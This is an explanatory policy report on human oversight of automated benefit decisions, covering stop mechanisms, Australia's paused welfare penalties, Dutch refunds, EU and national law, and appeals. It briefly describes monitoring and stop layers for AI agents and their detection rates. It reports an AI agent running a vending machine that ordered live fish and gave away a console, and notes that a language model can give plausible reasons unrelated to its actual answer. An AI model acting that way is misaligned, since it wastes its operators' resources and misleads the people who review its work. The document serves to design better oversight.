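Suppose the tax office changes the layout of its records and the benefits system starts misreading them, so its error rate jumps from 2% to 10%. The head of benefits decisions can learn from audits and monitors that something is wrong, but claimants are no better off until somebody changes what the system does.

Averaged over a 30-day month, the agency makes 3,333 decisions a day, so the fault adds about 267 wrong decisions daily. It causes 800 extra errors if the agency finds and stops it in three days, and 8,000 if that takes 30 days. After three days, staff have 10,000 decisions to re-examine, which would take 14 reviewers a month. After 30 days they have 100,000, which would take 139 reviewers a month.

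That delay includes the time to notice the fault, decide what to do and do it. Better monitoring shortens only the time to notice the fault.

### From a tighter limit to a shutdown

The governor can respond in several ways, from mild to severe. At the benefits agency, they might work like this:

| Step | Who can order it | How fast it works | What it costs the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tighten a limit, such as the maximum payment per claim | Duty manager | Minutes, if the limit is a setting | People with larger claims wait for a caseworker |
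| Send more claims to people | Duty manager, up to the number staff can handle | The same day, if staff are free | 6 euros a claim and a longer queue |
| Pause one function, such as granting claims that rely on tax records | Duty manager | Minutes | Those claimants wait |
| Return to an earlier version | Head of benefits decisions | Hours or days, if the old version still runs | Old errors come back |
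| Shut the system down | Duty manager in an emergency, otherwise the head | Minutes to stop, perhaps months to restart | Everyone waits, unless staff can take over |

The right response depends on a fault's cause as well as its severity. A lower payment limit would do little about the tax-record fault, because a wrong payment of 600 euros looks the same as a correct one. Going back to an earlier version of the system would not help either, because it would also misread the new layout. Pausing the claims that rely on tax records would stop the errors and let the other claims continue.

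A junior manager should be able to stop the system without asking anyone, while only the head can restart it. A mistaken one-day pause delays up to 3,333 claims, but the delay ends the next day. Waiting a day for permission lets through another 267 wrong decisions. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents* that European regulators can also require a supplier to withdraw or recall an AI system that breaks the EU's rules.

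### Setting the trigger

To catch the fault within three days, the agency needs a daily sample as well as its monthly audit. Suppose auditors re-examine 100 decisions a day, at a cost of 18,000 euros a month. They would find about two errors on a normal day and about ten on a day with the fault.

If the agency stopped the system whenever it found five or more errors in a day, it would respond on 98% of faulty days. But chance alone would produce that many errors on about 19 normal days a year. If each false stop lasted a day, these stops would delay about 62,000 claims a year. Raising the threshold to seven errors would reduce false stops to one or two a year, and the agency would still almost always catch a fault within three days.

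The agency could use both numbers. Five errors would prompt staff to check another 100 decisions the same day, and seven would stop the system.

### Automatic stops and authority modes

Some stops need no human decision. The agency's mandate already contains two, the daily spending cap and the expiry date. A third could pause any claim whose tax record arrives in an unfamiliar layout, which would have caught this fault on the first morning. Automatic stops are most useful when nobody is at work. Over an unstaffed weekend, this fault would otherwise add about 530 wrong decisions.

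*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more elaborate design for robots. Software outside the AI agent checks each action before it starts and monitors it while it runs. This software can let the action continue, pause it, stop it, return to an earlier safe state or hand control to a person. Whoever deploys the robot can require human approval for every action or only for escalated ones, let people interrupt or take over, or limit them to reviewing actions afterwards.

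With modes like these, the benefits agency could move tax-record claims from later review to prior approval by changing a setting, but it would still need people to give that approval.

In 1,000 randomised trials with simulated robots, the layer blocked 96% of unauthorised actions before they began. It did less well when conditions changed during an action, though with the layer the share of unsafe actions that continued fell from 100% to 22%. It detected 61% of violations in progress, but that figure is weak evidence of how well real monitors would work, because the researchers had set the simulated detectors to catch 60% on average.

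Repeated checks help if they are independent. A monitor that catches 60% of violations in each check would catch 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%, in three checks. But a monitor that applies the rule on part-time earnings incorrectly will miss the same error every time.

### What a stop can't undo

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that off-switches and rollbacks will work well for AI agents. A switch that reacts to particular events works only if its designers foresaw those events, and a rollback needs a safe state to return to. They describe an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters. Claude ordered live fish and gave away a PlayStation 5, and switching it off afterwards would not have recovered the console.

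The point about foresight applies mainly to automatic triggers, since a manager with a manual switch only has to notice that something is wrong. Irreversible actions are harder to handle. When the benefits agent asks an employer to confirm someone's wages, the employer learns that this person has claimed benefits, and a rollback cannot undo that. If the switch cuts the agent off after it has sent a payment but before it has recorded it, a caseworker may pay the same claim again. Other offices may also have acted on a wrong decision. If the city has used that decision to set someone's rent support, correcting the agency's file does not correct the city's copy.

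The agency can reduce these problems in advance by having the agent finish or cancel the claim it is processing before it halts, and by keeping a log of every outside system the agent has changed. It can also hold each payment for a day, so that a manager who discovers the fault can still cancel the previous day's mistaken payments. But then everyone waits a day longer for their payment every month, even when nothing has gone wrong.

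### Who takes over

The power to stop the system is a safeguard only if there is an adequate fallback, meaning the staff and procedure that take over when the system stops. The benefits agency has 28 reviewers, enough for 20,000 claims a month. With the system off, nobody would decide the other 80,000, and the backlog would grow by about 2,700 claims a day. After a week or two, the agency's head would be under heavy pressure to restart the system even if it was still faulty.

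Keeping another 111 reviewers in reserve would cancel most of the savings from automation. A cheaper plan is to train 40 officials who normally do other work. Working full time, they could decide 28,800 claims a month, a little over a third of the gap. The agency would therefore have to decide claims from people without savings first and perhaps make provisional payments to the rest. It would also need paper forms and a written checklist, in case the fault also disables the case system.

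These officials would lose their skills without practice, as the Patriot crews did. They could keep in practice by auditing the daily sample of 100 decisions, which takes 500 hours a month, or about 12 hours for each of the 40 officials. The agency should also rehearse, for example by switching off one function for a morning each year and checking whether claims still get decided.

Governments can stop some systems with hardly any fallback in place. If a government pauses a system that takes benefits away, for example, claimants keep getting paid. Officials can still be slow to stop such a system.

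### Australia's paused penalties

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework penalises unemployed people who repeatedly miss appointments, job searches or other required tasks. It runs mostly on automated software, though not on AI agents. After a third penalty, people lose their benefit for four weeks and have to reapply. Until April 2022, the law required officials to impose these penalties if someone had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may" in the law, so somebody had to consider each person's circumstances before cancelling a payment.

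The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes how the software kept cancelling payments automatically. Policy staff at the employment department knew about the automation but assumed that the department's lawyers did too. Services Australia, the agency that makes the payments, asked about the new wording and then accepted that nothing needed to change.

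| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 2022 | The new law takes effect, but the software stays the same |
| September 2023 | Outside lawyers working on another matter warn the department |
| March 2024 | The department receives draft legal advice |
| 4 July 2024 | The department's secretary pauses these cancellations, with no public announcement |
| September 2024 | The department receives the final advice and pauses a second kind of cancellation |
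| November 2024 | Officials brief the ombudsman |
| March 2025 | The department pauses further cancellations and reductions |

The error went unnoticed for 17 months, and the department then took almost ten more months to act on the warning. In all, 964 people lost their payments. If the cancellations were spread evenly, about 350 came after the first warning and more than 100 after the draft advice. Yet when the department published its figures in November 2024, it said it had "immediately stopped" the cancellations in July.

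The ombudsman wasn't sure the department should have paused in September 2023, when it knew only of a risk. But he thought it should have acted quickly once it had the draft advice, and that it had instead left job seekers to bear the risk.

The delay is even harder to defend because an early pause would probably have cost only about A$55,000 a month at 2025 rates, based on roughly 36 cancellations a month, each worth four weeks of benefit. The department could have paid that while its lawyers finished their work, then resumed cancellations if they found nothing wrong.

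The pause was also incomplete. After the department decided to pause cancellations, the system automatically cancelled another 45 people's payments under a separate rule for people who don't get back in touch within four weeks of a notice. A governor should therefore test a pause in the same way as any other limit. Repairs need testing too. In 2023 the department fixed two older faults that had kept people in the penalty stage for too long, but the fixes created a new fault that wrongly imposed 99 penalties on 73 people.

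ACOSS (2025), a national body that campaigns against poverty, had called for suspending the whole framework. It pointed out that temporary payment suspensions affected nearly 240,000 people every three months. The department's pauses up to March 2025 covered cancellations and reductions, not these suspensions.

Restarting took far longer than stopping. In August 2026 Duggan, the secretary of the employment department (DEWR), wrote in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that paused powers would resume only once he was satisfied that the decisions and software complied with the law. According to DEWR, two functions resumed on 26 October 2026, and the rest should follow in early 2027. By then cancellations, which were paused first, will have been off for about two and a half years. An agency that had to stop paying people during such a pause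 could not wait nearly that long.

Dutch officials faced a similar decision over OxRec, an algorithm that predicts whether someone will reoffend. The probation service had used it since 2018 with formulas swapped by mistake. The justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) shared its preliminary findings with the service and the ministry in mid-2025, according to the state secretary's answers to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. In February 2026, the inspectorate calculated in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering* (2026) that about a quarter of recommendations had misjudged the risk. It told the service to fix the algorithm quickly or suspend it.

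### Finding and repaying everyone affected

Stopping a fault does not help the people it has already harmed. At the benefits agency, staff would list every decision made since the tax office changed its records, run those claims through the corrected system, and check each claim whose result changes. They can do this only if the agency has kept the original documents and a record of which version of the system made each decision.

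The agency should pay anyone it underpaid immediately, without waiting for an appeal. It should be slower to reclaim overpayments, which people may already have spent. If all the extra errors were overpayments of 600 euros each, writing them off would cost 480,000 euros after three days and 4.8 million after thirty.

Australia's department reviewed the cases of the 964 people without waiting for them to claim. DEWR's *Compensation for Detriment caused by Defective Administration* explains that the department used a separate compensation scheme because social security law limits back payments. Reviewing officers assumed the process had been defective and asked whether an official who had considered the person's circumstances, such as illness, homelessness or domestic violence, would probably have continued the payment. If so, the person got four weeks of benefit. If the files didn't support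 that, the person could send more information before a second decision. Everyone could claim for further losses.

People in later groups have to apply, including those whose payments the software cancelled too early under the four-week rule, in some cases as far back as December 2020. DEWR's *Compensation for cancellation of income support payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework* says the department uses its own data to find those most likely to qualify and emails them an invitation. Asking people to apply has a purpose, because government records may not show how losing the payment affected them. But people in the worst circumstances may be the least likely to answer an email about a decision from years ago.

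Having to provide evidence is another obstacle. Shepparton News reported in June 2026 that many people had needed detailed historical documents to get their money back. The department now usually accepts a written statement as evidence of the lost benefit, and asks for proof of other losses above A$250.

The Dutch government chose a simpler method for students whom its student finance agency, DUO, had accused of lying about living away from home. It refunded all the fines and the grants it had reclaimed, without trying to work out who had broken the rules. Journalists had reported in June 2023 that students from ethnic minorities were noticeably more likely to be accused. DutchNews' *10,000 students accused of grant fraud to be refunded* (2024) reports that the government set aside 61 million euros for about 10,000 people, or 6,100 euros each on average.

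Individual reviews might have cost less than a blanket refund. If one student in ten had cheated, excluding them would have saved about 610 euros per case, far more than a quick file review costs. But some of the original findings rested on conversations with neighbours, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Repayment of unjust DUO fines could take years*, so a new review might have had little reliable evidence. A blanket refund also spares innocent people from proving their case again.

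The ministry made its first payments, to several dozen students, only in February 2025, about 20 months after the story broke, according to Erasmus Magazine's *First students to receive compensation for discrimination by DUO* (2025). The government later extended compensation to the checks themselves, and some 12,000 students whom inspectors had visited at home will get 500 euros each, according to DutchNews' *Students who faced discrimination by Duo to get compensation*. A governor who searched only for wrong decisions would have missed students who went through a discriminatory inspection but never had to pay anything back.

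Finally, the governor has to change the mandate to keep the fault from returning. DEWR promised in *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) that a human decision-maker would consider each person's circumstances before any penalty reduced or cancelled their payment, and that it would remove automation where the law required it. The department has been slower to adopt general safeguards. The 2022 law that changed "must" to "may" also required it to set up a Digital Protections Framework for its use of technology. The department consulted the public on a draft in September 2026, more than four years later, and was still considering the responses after the first two functions had resumed.

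## What the law requires the human to do

In 2022, Australia's parliament changed "must" to "may" in legislation, putting an official back into decisions that software had been making alone. Other laws give the human a different role. The benefits agency lets its system grant claims and has caseworkers decide the rest, an arrangement that only some of these laws would allow.

| Rule | Applies from | Whom it requires | Would a governor alone be enough? |
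|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22 | 25 May 2018 | An approver, unless an exception applies | For a public agency, usually only if a law authorises the automated decision and sets safeguards |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Someone who can monitor, override and stop the system | Only if the governor's staff can do this while the system runs |
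| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | 5 February 2026 | A person for anyone who asks | Yes, with that safeguard, but the limits are tighter for health and other sensitive data |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | 3 April 2026 for its minimum practices | "Suitable" oversight, and human review on appeal where appropriate | Probably, if people can appeal |
| German Administrative Procedure Act, section 35a | 1 January 2017 | An official wherever the law leaves discretion | Yes, if a law permits automation and leaves no discretion |
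| Canadian Directive on Automated Decision-Making | 1 April 2020 | An approver at the upper two of four impact levels | Yes, at the lower two levels |
| Australian law | Varies | Varies | Depends on the statute behind each decision |

### Europe's rule on solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. European regulators' 2018 guidance gives both entitlement to a social benefit and denial of one as examples of legal effects. The benefits agency therefore can't avoid the rule by automating only the decisions that grant claims.

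Article 22 has three exceptions, for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A public agency will usually need a law that authorises the decision, and that law must set suitable safeguards. A system with a governor but no approvers can therefore comply, but only after a legislature has agreed to it.

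An agency can also avoid the rule by having a person take part in each decision. *Meaningful Human Intervention*, a March 2025 consultation document from the Dutch data protection authority, treats a decision as "solely" automated when no human intervenes meaningfully. It builds on the 2018 guidance, under which the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and the review must be more than "a token gesture".

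The EU's Court of Justice tightened this test on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit-rating company. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman would have had no way to get the score explained, because the bank couldn't explain it and SCHUFA wouldn't have had to. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

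If a court applied this reasoning to the benefits agency, the system's proposed refusals could count as decisions even though a caseworker signs each one. The agency couldn't prove otherwise from its approval rate alone, because a perfect reviewer would uphold 95% of the proposed refusals, close to the roughly 97% its actual reviewers uphold. It would need better evidence, such as how many planted errors its staff catch.

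The rule also gives agencies an incentive to argue that their reviewers are meaningfully involved, because if a court agrees, neither Article 22 nor the safeguards attached to its exceptions apply. A claimant whose case got a quick signature could then have fewer rights than one whose case was openly decided by software.

Article 22 may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed, as part of its Digital Omnibus package. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that this would replace a prohibition with limited exceptions. By March 2026, a draft from the Council of the EU, where member states negotiate, appeared to have dropped the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). An April compromise kept the prohibition too, according to the Council's explanatory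 note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). The compromise also clarified that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. That would help banks and insurers more than benefits agencies, which rarely have contracts with their claimants.

The Council agreed its full negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). The 2018 wording applies until the two institutions agree on a new text.

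### The AI Act's overseer

The GDPR's rule depends on who makes the decision, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act covers how people supervise the system. Providers must design high-risk AI systems to be "effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. These abilities need only be "appropriate and proportionate" to the circumstances.

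The role Article 14 describes is close to that of an on-the-loop operator, because the article doesn't generally require anyone to approve a decision before it takes effect. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a watch list. Nobody may act on a match until two people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities where the requirement would be disproportionate.

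A governor who sees only a monthly report would probably not meet the requirement, since nobody could intervene while the system was running. The benefits agency is more likely to comply because it checks a daily sample, its duty manager can stop the system within minutes, and its caseworkers can reverse a decision. The text allows people to reverse an output as well as prevent it, so oversight can include checks after a decision is made.

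The duties for systems that decide eligibility for public benefits were due to start in August 2026. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reported that the Parliament and Council agreed in May to postpone them. The new dates became law in July. The Act's original text gives public authorities until August 2030 to make systems they already use comply, unless they change the design significantly before then.

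Most of Article 14 binds the provider that builds the system, not the agency that uses it. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the agency must assign competent, trained people with the authority to act, must monitor the system, and must suspend it if it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. But they find no clear duty to carry out the oversight measures the provider designed. The agency must follow the provider's instructions, and a regulator could argue that this includes any instructions on oversight. An agency that builds its own system avoids the problem because it is also the provider.

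*Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024) criticises both laws for neglecting the quality of human oversight and how overseers fit into an organisation's governance. An agency could appoint a qualified overseer, give them a stop button, and still leave them with too many cases or too little information to know when to use it.

### Whether agents need a record of each action

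AI agents make Article 14 harder to apply. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that off-switches and rollbacks will work well, and they argue that Article 14 naively assumes people can follow what an agent is doing in real time. In April and May 2026, participants in a European Commission forum disagreed about what the agency should do about this.

*Article 14 at runtime* argues that approving a model before deployment can't be enough, because an agent does its damage through individual actions. The post recommends recording a reason for each consequential action and keeping tamper-evident logs. Each entry in these logs contains a code calculated from the previous entry, so if someone changes an old entry, it no longer matches the code in the next one.

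Remy Wehrung, a commenter, replied that this starts too late. Wehrung argued that an agent acts on authority somebody gave it, so the agency should first justify giving one agent permission to read, export and delete data. Wehrung also warned that supervising every tool call could turn into prior authorisation for everything, and compared good oversight to banking, where nobody reviews each keystroke. Henri Sirkkavaara, who defended the post and promotes the logging tool it recommends, answered that banks do score every transaction and send a small share to people for review. He argued that without a record of what the agent did, the agency's justification is only its own word, which he called "governance-by-affidavit".

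By the end of the exchange, they largely agreed that an agency needs both. The AI Act supports part of each position. A separate provision, Article 12, requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically, and the agency must generally keep the logs for at least six months. But neither article explicitly requires the log to contain a reasoned decision on every action, and the technical standards that might settle the question have been delayed.

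Such records are easy to store. If the benefits agent takes four actions on each claim, six months of logs would contain 2.4 million entries, which is not much for a modern database. Reading every entry would be much harder. At ten seconds each, a month's 400,000 entries would occupy nine people full time, and they still wouldn't know whether the claimants got the right amount. A complete log is compatible with a governor's role because the governor can have software search it and staff examine a sample.

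### When other countries let software decide

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, as introduced in 2017, allows a fully automated decision only if a law permits it and officials have no discretion or margin of judgment. Software can apply a fixed income limit, but it can't decide alone whether to accept a late claim for "good reason" if the law leaves that to staff discretion. The boundary isn't always so clear, because finding the facts also takes judgment. Deciding whether two people live together as a couple may involve no legal discretion, yet an AI system could easily get it wrong.

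For social benefits, section 31a of Book X of the Social Code allows full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. The agency must also consider relevant facts from the claimant that the automated procedure would otherwise miss, which is in effect a legal duty to escalate. An AI system that can read a claimant's letter may meet this duty more easily than a form with fixed boxes, but only if the system recognises which facts matter.

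The UK moved towards making the human a governor when its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the old Article 22 with rules that generally permit significant automated decisions if safeguards are in place. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". When judging this, an agency must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. People must be told about the decision and be able to comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene.

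The rules are stricter for sensitive data such as health records. To automate decisions on disability claims, an agency would need either explicit consent or both a law that requires or authorises the decision and a reason of substantial public interest. An earlier British law, the Social Security Act 1998, allows decisions by "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible", which describes a governor more closely than most recent AI legislation does.

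Canada's directive, which the Treasury Board last revised in June 2025, ties the human role to the impact levels described earlier. At the lower two levels, a federal system can decide without direct human involvement. At the upper two, where the effects are harder to reverse, the process must include points where people intervene, and "the final decision must be made by a human". The rule is easy to understand, and it doesn't require an approver for decisions that don't need one. But at the upper levels it requires an approver even if the agency's own data show that approvers make the results worse.

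The White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Federal agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices, which include testing before deployment, ongoing monitoring, staff training and an impact assessment. These are mostly a governor's tasks. Agencies must also provide "human oversight, intervention, and accountability suitable for high-impact use cases". The memorandum doesn't specify the human's role, just as the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't define "appropriate" judgment. An agency must stop using a high-impact system that doesn't comply, but its chief AI officer can waive individual practices.

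Australia has relied on separate statutes. Its social security law lets the department's secretary arrange for computer programs to make decisions "under the Secretary's control", and treats the results as the secretary's own. Without a provision like this, a machine's decision may have no legal force. In 2018 the Federal Court heard the case of a taxpayer named Pintarich, who had received a computer-generated letter that seemed to waive the interest on his tax debt. Most of the judges held that no decision existed because no official had gone through the mental process of making one, so he still owed the interest.

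The Robodebt inquiry recommended a consistent legal framework under which agencies would tell people in plain language when they automate decisions, give them a clear route to review, and make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. It also proposed a body to monitor and audit automated decisions, which would be a check on governors. In November 2023 the government accepted all 56 recommendations, at least in principle, and a year later it began consulting on the framework. A narrower reform takes effect on 10 December 2026. It will require organisations covered by the Privacy Act, including federal agencies, to state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions their software makes or substantially helps to make.

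Publishing the business rules would have exposed income averaging to outside lawyers years earlier, so the inquiry's proposals address what went wrong in Robodebt better than just requiring a human signature would.

### Legal forms of oversight and the European supervisor's tests

In *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* (automated decision-making), Goldenfein objects to treating "human oversight" as one thing. He distinguishes legal regimes by the position they give the overseer within an organisation, since the law may require a final decision-maker, a system operator or a "supply chain input". He argues that these arrangements lead to different working conditions and distributions of liability, and that managers use them to balance compliance against efficiency.

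His categories fit several of the rules above. Canada's upper impact levels require a final decision-maker, and the AI Act mostly describes a system operator. The clinicians in Medicare's WISeR programme are an example of a supply-chain input, since they work for the contractor and the government buys their review as part of a service. Their signature meets a legal requirement, but their employer decides how many requests they see and how long they have for each.

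None of these people is necessarily a governor. In Goldenfein's account, an organisation controls the means and purposes of automation, and the overseer works within arrangements the organisation has set up. A law that regulates only the overseer can leave the governor's decisions unregulated. Goldenfein is also sceptical of the evidence on both sides of the debate, because researchers often generalise from stylised experiments to workplaces that have little in common with them.

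The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, takes a more practical approach in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) and does not interpret the law. The paper calls oversight meaningful if it improves decisions and effective if it has a real benefit, such as preventing harm. It adopts four conditions from research by Sarah Sterz and colleagues: the overseer needs a means of intervening, the information to judge the system's decisions, the freedom to override them, and intentions that suit the role.

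These conditions are a stricter test than asking whether someone could have intervened. The Patriot officer who ordered the launchers to ready didn't meet the condition on information. In Poland, an algorithm sorted unemployed people into groups for different levels of support. Advisers had the formal power to change its results, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited them from using it.

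Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS proposes a "presumption of automation by default", meaning that the organisation should treat the system as if it were deciding alone. This would remove much of the incentive to present a quick signature as meaningful involvement. If the benefits agency adopted the presumption, everyone it refused would have the same safeguards, whether or not a caseworker had signed the refusal.

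The 2025 paper concentrates on real-time oversight, which the EDPS considers the most consequential kind because a person can still act before a decision takes effect. That reasoning holds for a visible error in one case but is less convincing for a misread rule, which may become apparent only when auditors compare many cases. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (May 2026) gives more attention to the governor's work. It covers operators' needs, such as workload limits and the power to halt the system without reprisal, as well as error-detection rates, planted anomalies, independent audits and samples of decision logs.

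The checklist suggests, as an example, sampling 10% of logs. Fully re-examining 10,000 decisions a month would take the benefits agency 14 reviewers and cost 60,000 euros, and would reduce the margin of error from about 0.9 points to 0.3. Under the same 10% rule, an agency with only 1,000 decisions a month would sample 100 and learn very little. A law that requires audits should therefore specify how precise the result must be, rather than what share of decisions to sample.

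The EDPS also advises against deploying a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly. A regulator would have to apply this advice carefully to the benefits agency, which sends every proposed refusal to a caseworker. If the agency does this because a refusal can do serious harm, the referrals are a deliberate limit on the system. But if caseworkers are needed because the system can't read payslips, the agency should fix the system before deploying it.

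### Notice and reasons

People can't challenge a decision they don't know about or understand. The GDPR requires an organisation to tell people when it makes solely automated decisions of the kind Article 22 covers, and to give "meaningful information about the logic involved". The AI Act will also require an agency to tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them, so the agency can't avoid this duty by adding a human approver.

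US policy has moved the other way. M-25-21 replaced a March 2024 memorandum that required federal agencies to notify people harmed by AI-enabled decisions and, where practicable, let them opt out in favour of a human. M-25-21 keeps human review and appeals but has no general requirement for individual notice or an opt-out. Someone may therefore be able to appeal a decision without knowing that AI was involved.

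The Constitution sets minimum procedures for cutting off some benefits. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must give welfare recipients notice, reasons and a hearing before it stops their payments. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court held that the government could stop disability benefits without a full hearing first. It weighed what the person stood to lose, the risk of error, how much another safeguard would reduce that risk, and the cost to the government. The formula for deciding which claims to review uses nearly the same quantities, although the Court put no numbers on them.

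European courts have been more specific about reasons. In a February 2025 case, a mobile phone company had refused a customer in Austria a contract costing about 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of how the system had actually used her data, and that a complicated formula wouldn't be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result.

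The benefits agency could do this by rerunning a refused claim with a different income. It could then explain in a letter that the claimant would have qualified if the March payslip had been 150 euros lower. Rerunning the claim is more reliable than asking a language model to explain its answer, because a model can produce a plausible reason that played no part in that answer. But the letter would also need to name the legal rule, because the income threshold alone would not show whether the agency had applied the right one.

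The AI Act also gives people significantly harmed by a decision the right to a clear explanation of the high-risk system's role in it and of the decision's main elements. An older provision of German law is more permissive, letting agencies omit reasons for automated decisions if the circumstances of the case don't call for them. This may be harmless when an agency grants a claim in full, but it would be a poor rule for refusals.

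### Appeals as human intervention

An appeal brings in a human when the person affected asks for one. That person often has information the system lacks, and the agency pays for a review only when someone requests it. In theory, this makes appeals an efficient complement to a governor. The GDPR's right to "human intervention", the UK's safeguards and M-25-21 all rely on appeals to some extent.

A right to appeal works much less well if few people use it. KFF, a US health-policy research organisation, found that in 2023 patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of refused requests for advance approval in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare. Insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the refusals that were appealed. Even if the cases nobody appealed were weaker on average, many patients probably went without treatment that an appeal would have secured.

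The benefits agency can expect the same problem. If caseworkers catch half of the 1,000 errors among its proposed refusals each month, 500 people will still be wrongly refused. If 12% of them appeal and all win, 60 people will get their money and the other 440 will go without it.

UK figures for Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, are similar. Ministers told Parliament around 2020 that claimants had appealed about one in ten decisions since the benefit began in 2013, and that tribunals had overturned about half of the decisions appealed. Many of the original decisions were favourable, so the share of dissatisfied claimants who appealed must have been higher than one in ten. Tribunals have often said they changed the result because of what claimants told them at the hearing, which gives some support to the idea that human review works best when it brings in new information.

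Each extra stage also discourages people. In 2013 the UK began requiring most benefit claimants to ask the department to reconsider its decision before they could appeal to a tribunal. Appeals then fell sharply. Some people no longer needed a tribunal because the department had changed its decision, but others may have given up, and the number of appeals doesn't measure how many did.

Cowan and Halliday's 2003 study of people who had been refused help with homelessness by two English councils helps explain why people don't appeal. Some didn't know they had a right to a review, and some were exhausted by the application. Others thought the council would only defend its decision, or believed the rules left no room for a different answer. A computer-generated letter could easily reinforce that last belief, even if the system had applied the rules incorrectly.

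Some people with good cases are more likely to appeal than others. Avenancio-León and Howard (2022) examined property tax in Cook County, Illinois, where officials use statistical models to estimate home values. Black and Hispanic homeowners were less likely than other owners to appeal against their valuations, less likely to win, and tended to get smaller reductions when they won. Appeals therefore widened an existing gap in the tax. Homeowners differ from benefit claimants, but both have to notice an error, gather evidence and persuade an official.

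An agency can reduce these differences by making appeals easier. It could include a one-click request in every refusal, accept a phone call in place of a form, and continue payments during an appeal against a cut. It can also send cases for review without waiting for a request. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal, it must automatically forward the case to an independent reviewer. If the benefits agency did the same when it refused people it knew to be ill or homeless, it would reach some of those least likely to appeal, though each forwarded case would add to the cost.

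Winning an appeal may still change nothing for anyone else. From March 2017, members of Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled that averaged income didn't prove a Robodebt debt. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, and the government didn't challenge the rulings in a higher forum but kept using the method to demand money from other people. A mandate could prevent this by requiring the head of benefits decisions to suspend a rule within days of a tribunal rejecting it, or to appeal and publish the reasons for keeping it.

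## Who answers for the results, and the staff and skills the role needs

Suppose the benefits system misreads a woman's payslip and grants her 600 euros a month that she isn't entitled to. An audit finds the mistake a year later, after she has received 7,200 euros. No official ever looked at her claim, so she has no caseworker to ask why it was decided wrongly. The head of benefits decisions knows of the claim only as part of a monthly total.

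The head did decide, though, to accept about 1,000 wrongful payments a month. The head signed a mandate that leaves most grants unreviewed because checking every grant would probably cost more than it saved. That can be a reasonable choice even though it is certain to harm some people. It differs from a caseworker's decision on one file, so the head should answer for different things. The head has to show that the accepted error rate was better than the alternatives, and that the agency noticed when the rate rose and repaired the damage.

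The woman needs the error corrected more than she needs to know who caused it. The agency can write off her debt if she spent the money in good faith, and work out later whether the head, the supplier or whoever scanned the payslip was at fault.

The AI system can't share the responsibility. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, point out that accountability works on people because they respond to reward and punishment, and that nobody can guarantee a digital system is averse to punishment. They would treat AI as part of an agency's structure, like its hierarchy or written procedures, with clear lines of accountability to humans for every decision it affects.

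### The moral crumple zone

The wrong person can be held accountable. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how people blame the nearest operator for the failure of a system that the operator could barely control. The operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and they responded in a way that stalled the aircraft. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. But Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had started replacing them, though not yet on this plane. Elish argues that "human error" usually means the operator's error and not the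 designer's, though she doesn't claim that the pilots made no mistakes.

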